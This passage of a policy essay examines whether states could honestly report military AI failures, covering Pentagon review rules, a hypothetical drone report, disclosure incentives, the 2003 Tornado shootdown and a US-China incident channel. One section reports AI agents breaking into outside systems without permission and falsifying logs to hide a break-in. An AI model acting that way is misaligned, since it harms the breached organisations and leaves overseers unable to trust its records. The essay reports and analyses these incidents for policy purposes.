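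A clause that applies to the general-purpose model avoids this problem but would miss failures that depend on how an army uses the model. A certifier could test whether the model follows instructions, invents facts or can be manipulated, and could publish much of the result because the civil product is not secret. These tests would not show whether the targeting aid mistakes tractors for launchers in the snow, because that depends on the cameras, the added training data and the officer at the screen. The best scope would probably combine public reports on the general-purpose model with more limited reports on the functions an army uses it for.

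### Can a defence ministry certify its own weapons?

The American procedure for autonomous weapons, one of the few that outsiders can study in detail, has none of the separation that Article 8 requires of a nuclear regulator.

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The latest publicly known version is from January 2023. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, Trump ordered an update within 90 days, so it was due in early September. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since.

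Under that version, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must review it again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon has been tested against realistic enemy action, that somebody will monitor it for changes that could cause failures, and that it will break off an attack or consult an operator if it can't stay within the intended time and area.

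The invented drone would have to meet this serious list of requirements, because it chooses its own targets from a general class, armoured vehicles, and so counts as autonomous. The targeting aid would not need the three senior officials' approval. If it is part of a weapon system, it counts as semi-autonomous under the directive, because an officer selects each target, but it would still need testing. If it is not part of a weapon system, the directive doesn't apply. The system that marks tractors as launchers would therefore get less scrutiny than the drone, even though an officer with forty entries to check may add little protection.

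The reviewers and the working group that advises them all work for the department that wants the weapon. The under secretary for acquisition is in charge of buying, and the vice chairman represents the forces that will use it. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't require anyone to publish which weapons passed or failed.

The official most independent of the buyers is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who by law reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts that reduced the director's office from 94 people to about half that number. The group that teaches the rest of the department about responsible AI is even smaller. GAO found that the group had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation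 to address the shortage but had not done so by 22 October, according to KJZZ.

In a January speech, Hegseth, the department's head, said that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning the harm from AI that does not quite do what people intend. He may be right about the military balance, but the department's safety officials will find it harder to delay a weapon now that he has said this in public.

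Recent reforms bring buyers, users and testers closer together. On 30 September Hegseth created Project Agincourt to set up a military command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one office will coordinate investment in autonomous systems, design a new way of buying them and handle development testing. A task force that deploys the systems will also run their operational tests. A bill in the Senate Armed Services Committee would give a similar command its own budget and authority over operational testing.

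MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes a letter of 19 October in which the project's leaders promised that nobody would declare a system ready "on paper", and that exercises and combat would decide which ones survived. There is a case for this approach, because soldiers who depend on a drone will quickly reject one that crashes. They will be slower to notice the failure that other governments care about most, which is a drone that works well in most battles but crosses a border once in several thousand flights.

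The American nuclear navy shows that a military programme can regulate itself well. But its director serves for eight years and can keep a ship in port, while the officials who approve autonomous weapons are political appointees or officers with shorter terms and many other duties. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board would be a better model for a national certifier, because its experts oversee warhead plants and can see secret material without working for the Department of Energy, which is responsible for the plants.

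Congress could take a step in that direction by law. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a June bill, would write planning and oversight processes for autonomous weapons into the US Code. They would then be harder to change than a directive, which the department can rewrite itself. The bill would also make it policy to maximise the use of autonomy and AI as far as practicable.

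### A report entry on the drone

In 1994 five countries, including India and the United States, proposed guidance under which a national report should "demonstrate how each obligation has been met". An entry on the invented drone, written in that spirit, might read:

> The national certifier approved this autonomous attack drone after 300 test flights with satellite navigation jammed. The drone landed as designed every time. If it cannot determine its position for a set period, it ends its attack, disarms its warhead and lands. The operator can also order it by radio to land. Units have reported four incidents since the drone entered service.

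The drone's 300 successful landings in a row under jamming mean that its true failure rate is probably below 1%, provided that the tests resembled the battlefield. If it failed to land on one jammed flight in a hundred, the chance of such a run would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But an army that flew the drone 10,000 times under jamming could still lose control of it up to about a hundred times.

A rival state then sends two questions.

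| Question | Answer that secrecy would allow | What the state withholds, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tests include false satellite signals as well as jamming? | The tests covered all forms of interference that the certifier considers realistic. | The list of forms, because an enemy would use one that is not on it |
| What counts as an incident, and how many flights produced the four? | An incident is any strike on an unintended target, or any loss of control for more than a minute. | The number of flights, because it shows how many drones the army has and how hard it uses them |

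The question about false signals is a good one because they don't trigger the landing procedure. When jamming blocks the satellite signals, the drone detects that it is lost and lands. A false signal gives it a wrong but plausible position, so it keeps flying. The American directive lists both jamming and false signals among the causes of failure, so a competent reviewer would know to ask. But the answer helps the reviewer no more than Japan's 2010 report, which gave no wave height, helped its readers.

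The count of four incidents means very little without the number of flights. Four incidents in 400 flights would be one in 100, which is alarming for an armed drone, while four in 40,000 would be one in 10,000. The state could publish the rate instead, but not together with the count, because anyone with both could work out the number of flights. Four incidents at a rate of one per 1,000 flights, for example, would mean 4,000 flights. A treaty should therefore ask for rates in broad bands, such as "between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000", and leave the counts out.

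The entry may reveal too much. An enemy who reads that the drone lands when it can't determine its position has learned that jamming will bring it down. A power plant's safety features rarely help an attacker this directly. Some armies would omit the landing procedure from the report, and a few might build the drone without it.

A reader of the entry and the answers could conclude that the state has a certifier, that the certifier considered jamming, and that it has a definition of an incident. The reader could also quote the answer about interference if a false signal later led a drone astray. But the reader could not tell whether the drone is safe, whether it is safer than last year's model, or whether the certifier has ever refused anything. Whether the count of four is accurate is a separate problem. The question about refusals would have been the easiest for the state to answer in full,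 which is another reason to aim the review at the certifier.

### What exists to build on

States already accept a few related duties. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would break international law, but they don't have to publish the result. The United States isn't a party, but its Defense Department requires a legal review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09.

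The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched by the United States in 2023, comes closest to a list of safety obligations. It calls for training, well-defined uses, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly sixty countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024. They agreed to release "appropriate information" about what they do, but each country decides what is appropriate and nobody has a right to ask them questions.

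The REAIM summits on responsible military AI have lost support. Governments met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024, and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. The declaration encourages states to share information about their national oversight where security allows, which is roughly what a national report on the certifier would contain.

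The UN General Assembly has the widest membership. In December 2024 it adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, which asked governments for their views. The vote was 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. Another resolution a year later provided for informal discussions in Geneva in 2026. The Assembly's resolutions do not bind states, and neither of these created a duty to report.

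The most developed AI reporting scheme is for companies. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, launched a common questionnaire for developers of advanced AI, based on a G7 code of conduct. Developers describe how they identify risks, test their systems and handle incidents. The first twenty organisations published their answers that spring. The OECD doesn't audit the answers, and the scheme has no counterpart to the written questions that countries ask each other under the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

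| Starting point | Covers military AI? | Any reporting? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (2023) | Yes | Each state releases what it thinks appropriate | Not binding |
| REAIM summits (2023, 2024, 2026) | Yes | The 2026 text encourages states to share information on oversight | 35 signatories to the 2026 text, without the United States or China |
| UN resolutions (2024, 2025) | Yes | Governments may submit views | Discussion only |
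| OECD framework (2025) | No, it is for AI developers | Public answers to a common questionnaire | In operation, voluntary |
| Trager and colleagues' certification plan (2023) | No | An international body would assess each jurisdiction | A proposal |

A group of states could adopt the OECD's idea of a common questionnaire, fill it with the Political Declaration's measures, send it to their national certifiers and add a right to ask written questions. The signatories of the A Coruña text could start this among themselves without a treaty. They include several countries with major arms industries, such as France, Germany and Britain, but a first round would not cover the American, Chinese or Russian systems that worry other governments most. A treaty might never come into force if it copied the nuclear convention's rule that most of the states with working reactors had to join before it took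 effect.

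## Would rival militaries report AI failures truthfully?

The invented report entry on the attack drone contained no false statements but told foreign readers very little. An army might also lie, or leave out its worst failures. States with civil reactors had reasons to be open: an accident could harm other countries, outsiders could detect a large radioactive release, one bad operator damaged the whole industry, foreign engineers had useful advice, and most of the facts weren't secret. Some of these reasons apply partly to military AI, and others hardly apply at all.

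### How far the civil conditions hold

The harm from a military AI failure can easily cross a border, but other countries won't always want to prevent the failure. No government gains much from a nuclear meltdown abroad, but a rival does gain when an army's targeting aid wastes missiles on tractors, and would rather exploit the fault than help fix it. Rivals therefore only share an interest in preventing failures that both would regret, such as a strike on a neutral country's convoy or a malfunction that one side mistakes for an attack.

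Governments have not thought much about even those cases. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) He expects fatal mistakes to recur until a catastrophic one forces everyone to reconsider.

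Outsiders can often detect the harm from an AI failure, but they have more trouble finding the cause. The wreckage of a stray drone may show who built it, but not why it struck. Near misses are even harder to detect. If a targeting aid marks forty tractors as launchers and an officer rejects them all, people outside the headquarters may never find out, although a safety engineer could learn a great deal from the error.

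Unlike nuclear operators, armies barely share a reputation. When one army's drone fails, a rival manufacturer can use the failure to promote its own. States that oppose a ban on autonomous weapons share an interest in avoiding a scandal that would help the campaign for one, but they could try to avoid it by not reporting failures.

Foreign advice would have some value if it stayed general. An army could learn from a rival that it should test drones against false satellite signals as well as jamming, without revealing how its own drone performed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, seems to have had this kind of exchange in mind. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he said in November 2026 that he expected the two countries to share good methods for testing advanced models before release. Advice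 on a particular weapon would be harder to trust, because a rival might recommend a fix it knows how to defeat.

Secrecy is the clearest obstacle to applying the Convention's model to military AI, because an enemy can exploit a fault it reads about. But a fault is much less useful to an enemy once every unit has the repaired software, so an army might agree to report repaired faults long before it would agree to report current ones. A review every three years would suit this arrangement, because armies could repair faults before reporting them.

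### The inequality with military values

As with nuclear plants, a state discloses a weakness in its military AI if the value of outside advice (d × L) plus the expected penalty for hiding the weakness (q × P) is greater than the harm from disclosing it (C).

Suppose an army discovers that false satellite signals can send its drone over a border. Foreign advice would cut the probability of a serious accident by 0.0002, and such an accident would cost the state 10,000 units. The chance that others catch the army hiding the fault is 0.05, and the penalty would be 20 units. Disclosure would cost 8 units, mostly because enemies would learn how to mislead the drone. The benefit of disclosure is then

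**0.0002 × 10,000 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 + 1 = 3**

This is less than 8, so the state stays silent. If the chance of detection rises to 0.4, the left side becomes 2 + 8 = 10, and the state discloses. The two sides are equal when the chance of detection is 0.3.

| Case | Value of outside advice | Expected penalty for hiding | Total | Cost of disclosure | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection chance of 0.05 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 8 | Stay silent |
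| Detection chance of 0.4 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 8 | Disclose |
| Detection chance of 0.4, but no useful advice | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | No reason to disclose |
| Detection chance of 0.4, in wartime | 2 | 8 | 10 | 30 | Stay silent |

The values are invented, but they show why detection matters so much for armies. Rivals have little advice to offer each other and can't do much to reduce the harm of revealing a weakness, so truthful reporting has to depend mostly on the risk that a false report will be exposed. In wartime, even a high risk of exposure may not be enough to keep reports truthful.

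The detection chance in the formula has to be the chance that others discover the fault itself, because a government can admit that its drone hit the convoy and blame a careless operator. If nobody can disprove this, the government avoids most of the penalty and keeps the fault secret. Better detection of strikes would therefore lead governments to admit more of them, but not necessarily to be more truthful about the causes.

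### Raising the risk of exposure without inspectors

The victims are the most promising source of evidence. A state whose convoy has been hit can keep the wreckage, radar tracks and recordings of radio signals. If the recordings include false satellite signals, an explanation that blames a careless operator looks doubtful.

Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, can see unusual traffic on their own machines. Armies use them too, but contracts and secrecy laws would stop a provider from telling a foreign government what it sees. A provider is more likely to help when it hosts the victim's systems.

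Allies often buy the same weapons and so run into the same faults. They can press the manufacturer for an explanation, and each has a parliament and press. But they usually won't share what they learn with a common enemy, so these conditions encourage openness among allies more than between rivals.

Whistleblowers can expose what no sensor would detect, but they may take a long time to come forward. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the Soviet Union secretly built such weapons until defectors exposed the programme, and blame the treaty's heavy reliance on self-reporting. The first important defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, left in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect. A soldier who reveals a fault in a secret weapon also risks prison.

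An incident channel is an agreed line for reporting and asking about AI accidents. It doesn't detect anything by itself, but a government that has evidence can use it to ask a precise question without revealing that evidence. If the victims of the drone strike ask whether the drone had lost track of its position before it fired, the army has to answer without knowing what they recorded, which makes a false answer riskier.

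A government that attacked the convoy on purpose could also use the same channel to claim that its AI had malfunctioned. The victims would need their own evidence to tell that lie from an honest report.

### Who spoke first at the AI companies in 2026

Several AI companies faced a similar choice in 2026, after AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) entered computer systems without permission.

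| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
| An OpenAI agent accessed an Australian portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme | June | The Australian government learned of it on 10 September |
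| An incident at Google | 2026 | Google confirmed it after a press report |

Hugging Face knew that somebody had broken in, but not who. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face could see the harm in its own records, but only OpenAI could explain it. An army whose drone strayed over a border would be in much the same position as OpenAI, except that it could choose to withhold the cause.

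Anthropic is the clearest case of a company disclosing breaches before a victim or journalist did. Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches went back to April, so the disclosure wasn't immediate. By the end of July, the Hugging Face case had made such incidents a major story, and three outside organisations might have found traces in their own systems. Anthropic may have been acting on principle, but disclosure would also have been the better choice under the inequality.

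The Australian case took longer, with at least ten weeks passing between the agent's access to the portal and the day the government heard of it. The delay doesn't prove that OpenAI hid anything, since a company can fail to notice what one agent among thousands has done.

An AI system can also mislead its own operator. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 AI agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in and tried to conceal it by falsifying logs. A military certifier who relied on a drone's own records could pass a false account to other governments in good faith, so the victim's logs are better evidence than the operator's.

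Disclosing the incidents brought the companies political pressure. Sentinel, a forecasting group, reported that Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic demanding an account of what happened. Fifteen Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, and Senator Bernie Sanders called on American companies to pause AI development. Sentinel's forecasters gave only a 5% chance that the Senate would impose a pause before 2029 without a treaty with China, so the companies mostly faced scrutiny rather than a ban. The consequences could be worse for a military, since a general who admits a fault in wartime may lose a battle.

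These companies are an imperfect proxy for armed forces. Courts can order them to hand over documents, customers can leave, and employees can resign and talk to reporters. Most of their victims were not their enemies, and Hugging Face and OpenAI could compare their accounts of what had happened. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, published investigations of the case, which no military would allow a rival to do. If disclosure was late and patchy even under these conditions, rival militaries would probably do worse. On the other hand, air forces have investigated crashes for a century and have standing procedures for it, while the companies were improvising.

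### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing the pilot and navigator. Fourteen months later, Britain published a summary of its inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The summary is more candid about a semi-automated weapon than any report a safety treaty would be likely to obtain.

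The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. Its programmers had based the criteria for identifying these missiles on the many models available worldwide, so the criteria were very broad, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq had.

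The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could see less of the surrounding airspace than they should have. The Tornado did not reply to an automatic query meant to identify friendly aircraft.

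The ministry included British faults in the list. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, most likely because of a power fault that triggered no warning in the cockpit, and the instructions to aircrew about flying without it were misleading. Caplin (2004), the junior minister who gave the findings to Parliament on 14 May, said no single cause was to blame.

American investigators published their conclusion the same day. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent. Its officials attributed the misidentification to the failure of the British equipment. That was true, but this short account omits the broad criteria in the American computer.

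The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, was blunter. It reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war, including two incidents in which the system fired on friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The board found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators were trained to trust the software. This design suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. The board recommended giving operators more control.

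It also found that the identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The members were puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. The Pentagon published only a summary of the report and classified the rest.

The Patriot's software followed rules that people had written, whereas a modern AI model learns from data. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, still files The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) under two AI incidents. The comparison is fair for safety purposes because the crew, like the officer with the targeting aid, had little time and had learned to trust a computer, which then made a plausible mistake.

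### Did the alliance explain the openness?

The alliance helped. The Ministry of Defence wrote that it could not have obtained such an accurate picture without the US Army, which shared witness statements and technical information. A rival would have had the wreckage and the flight recorder but no statements from the men who fired.

But the same alliance was much less open about an incident six days later, on 28 March 2003, when an American A-10 aircraft mistakenly attacked a British vehicle, killing one soldier and wounding four. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*, a British parliamentary review from 2007, found that the Tornado inquiry took 12 months and reached the public two months later. The A-10 inquiry took 14 months, and Parliament waited another 20 months for the report, largely because Britain was trying to persuade the United States to declassify the American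 findings. The released version was heavily redacted.

Britain was also slow to report its own mistakes. After a British tank fired on another British tank near Basra, the inquiry took 28 months. After a marine died in a landing craft, publication took 26 months because the Royal Navy didn't know it had to publish. No foreign secrets were involved, so poor administration explains some of the silence.

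A case between adversaries is more useful for judging rivals. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The United States admitted the shooting the same day and published a censored inquiry the following month. The inquiry showed that the ship's automated combat system had recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. This was embarrassing to publish about a new warship. But the US Navy also said at first that the cruiser had been in international waters. Admiral William Crowe, formerly the country's top military officer, confirmed only in 1992 that it had been in Iranian waters.

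The United States could not have hidden the shooting from Iran. It was more open about the crew's mistake than about the ship's position, since disclosing the position would have strengthened Iran's complaint. Whether two states are allies therefore seems to affect how much technical detail they share, but whether a state admits the event at all depends more on what the victim already knows.

### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

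China and the United States, the two leading military AI powers, took a first step towards reporting AI failures in September 2026. They held an AI dialogue that month as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When President Xi Jinping visited Washington later in the month, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese version, and Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) gives the American one. The two versions match closely, except that the US government calls the technology super intelligence.

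The U.S.-China AI incident channel was still a plan in November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, described the channel as a way for the two countries to warn each other rapidly about serious incidents. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, thought the real questions were whether the text defined an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel.

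Experts who spoke to VOA expected the channel to deal mainly with AI agents that enter foreign systems without permission, or with accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

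Older hotlines between the United States and China have a poor record. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recounts that calls went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided near Hainan in 2001. China left the line between the defence ministries dormant during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, and calls on that line need 48 hours' notice. The embassy bombing is an especially bad precedent because China rejected the American explanation that faulty maps had led the United States to strike the wrong building. A government that said its drone had strayed by accident would need its rival to trust it even more.

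Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), quotes Xi calling more generally for guarding against AI's safety risks and keeping it under human control. VOA did not find the military understanding in any of the written statements released after the talks. By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

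United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The channel resembles the 1986 convention on notifying nuclear accidents more than the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It would carry news after something had gone wrong, and neither side would have to describe how it tests its systems. The understanding on human control, by contrast, limits how the two armies may use AI, but so far neither country has to report whether it keeps to that limit.

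### What rivals might gain from safety reports

Supporters of safety-only reporting can argue that governments have to choose between modest reports and none, because they are unlikely to agree to anything stricter soon. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Modest arrangements have also survived hostility better than strict ones. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear arsenals, included inspections. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia stopped the inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia still submitted a civil nuclear report in 2026, which risked exposing less than an inspection would. That lower risk makes reporting durable, but it is also part of the reason reports reveal so little.

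Rival armed forces have discussed accidents frankly before. In 1972, after years of near collisions between their ships and aircraft, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea. It set rules for manoeuvres but did not limit the size or armament of either fleet. Naval officers from both sides met every year to review the incidents, even when relations were at their worst in the 1980s. But both crews had usually been present at an incident and could bring photographs, so a false account had a high chance of detection. The model therefore suits drones that meet near a border better than software inside a headquarters, where the other side would not see a failure.

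Reports could also make a later explanation more believable. Suppose the state with the drone has reported minor failures for six years, including two that nobody else had noticed. If the drone then hits the convoy and the state calls it an accident, the victims have some reason to believe it. A state that had never admitted a failure would be harder to believe. Even a selfish government therefore has a motive to report some small faults honestly, because doing so makes it more credible in the few hours when credibility matters most.

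The Patriot case suggests that questions from other countries could have a domestic benefit. American officers had seen the identification system perform badly in exercises for years, and nobody fixed it. Somebody needed to keep asking about the fault. A foreign question every three years would be weak pressure, but a national certifier that had to respond in writing would at least need to find out the answer.

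### Unlimited weapons with a safety certificate

A safety certificate describes how often one weapon fails. The number of accidents also depends on how often armies use it, which a safety-only treaty does not limit. Suppose certification cuts the rate at which a drone strays over a border from one in 10,000 flights to one in 40,000. If the army then flies 100,000 missions a year instead of 10,000, neighbouring countries should expect 2.5 incidents a year instead of one, even though each flight is four times as safe.

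The Defense Science Board made the same point about the Patriot. With some 60 batteries and 41,000 flights, batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely error could kill somebody. An honest certifier could have approved the system based on its error rate alone.

The treaty would also not cover what the weapons can do when they work, which is mostly what rivals fear. A certificate that a drone reliably finds armoured vehicles would do little to reassure a country that has many of them. Liao told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than their adversaries. If both sides field such systems, a crisis could escalate because two certified systems reacted to each other as designed. Neither certifier could have tested for this, because neither would have had access to the other side's system.

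Governments may also take a report that lists no failures as evidence of safety. Suppose an army has four serious failures between review meetings and discloses each with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that it reports none is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A clean report is therefore the most likely result even from this army, and does little to distinguish it from an army that had no failures. A government that relaxed because of a clean report would be worse informed than one that received no report and knew it lacked the information.

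Wasil and colleagues conclude from the Biological Weapons Convention and other treaties that any international AI agreement will probably need verification. The Soviet Union could not have reported honestly under that convention without admitting to a forbidden programme. A safety-only AI treaty would forbid no weapon, so an army that reported a stray drone would be admitting only to an accident. Armies would therefore have less reason to lie, but they would still have valuable secrets to protect, and reviewers would be no better able to catch a lie.

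Supporters can answer the problem of silence with a more modest treaty that requires reports on events victims can check, and facts about the certifier, without suggesting that a certificate makes a weapon safe for neighbouring countries. This would not answer the objection about numbers, but a limited rule might. For example, both sides could agree to keep autonomous drones at least 50 kilometres from a shared border. A lost drone would then have to malfunction for longer before it reached anyone on the other side, and the neighbour's radar could detect some breaches without an inspector. But such a rule restricts where an army may deploy its weapons, so it is a restraint obligation.
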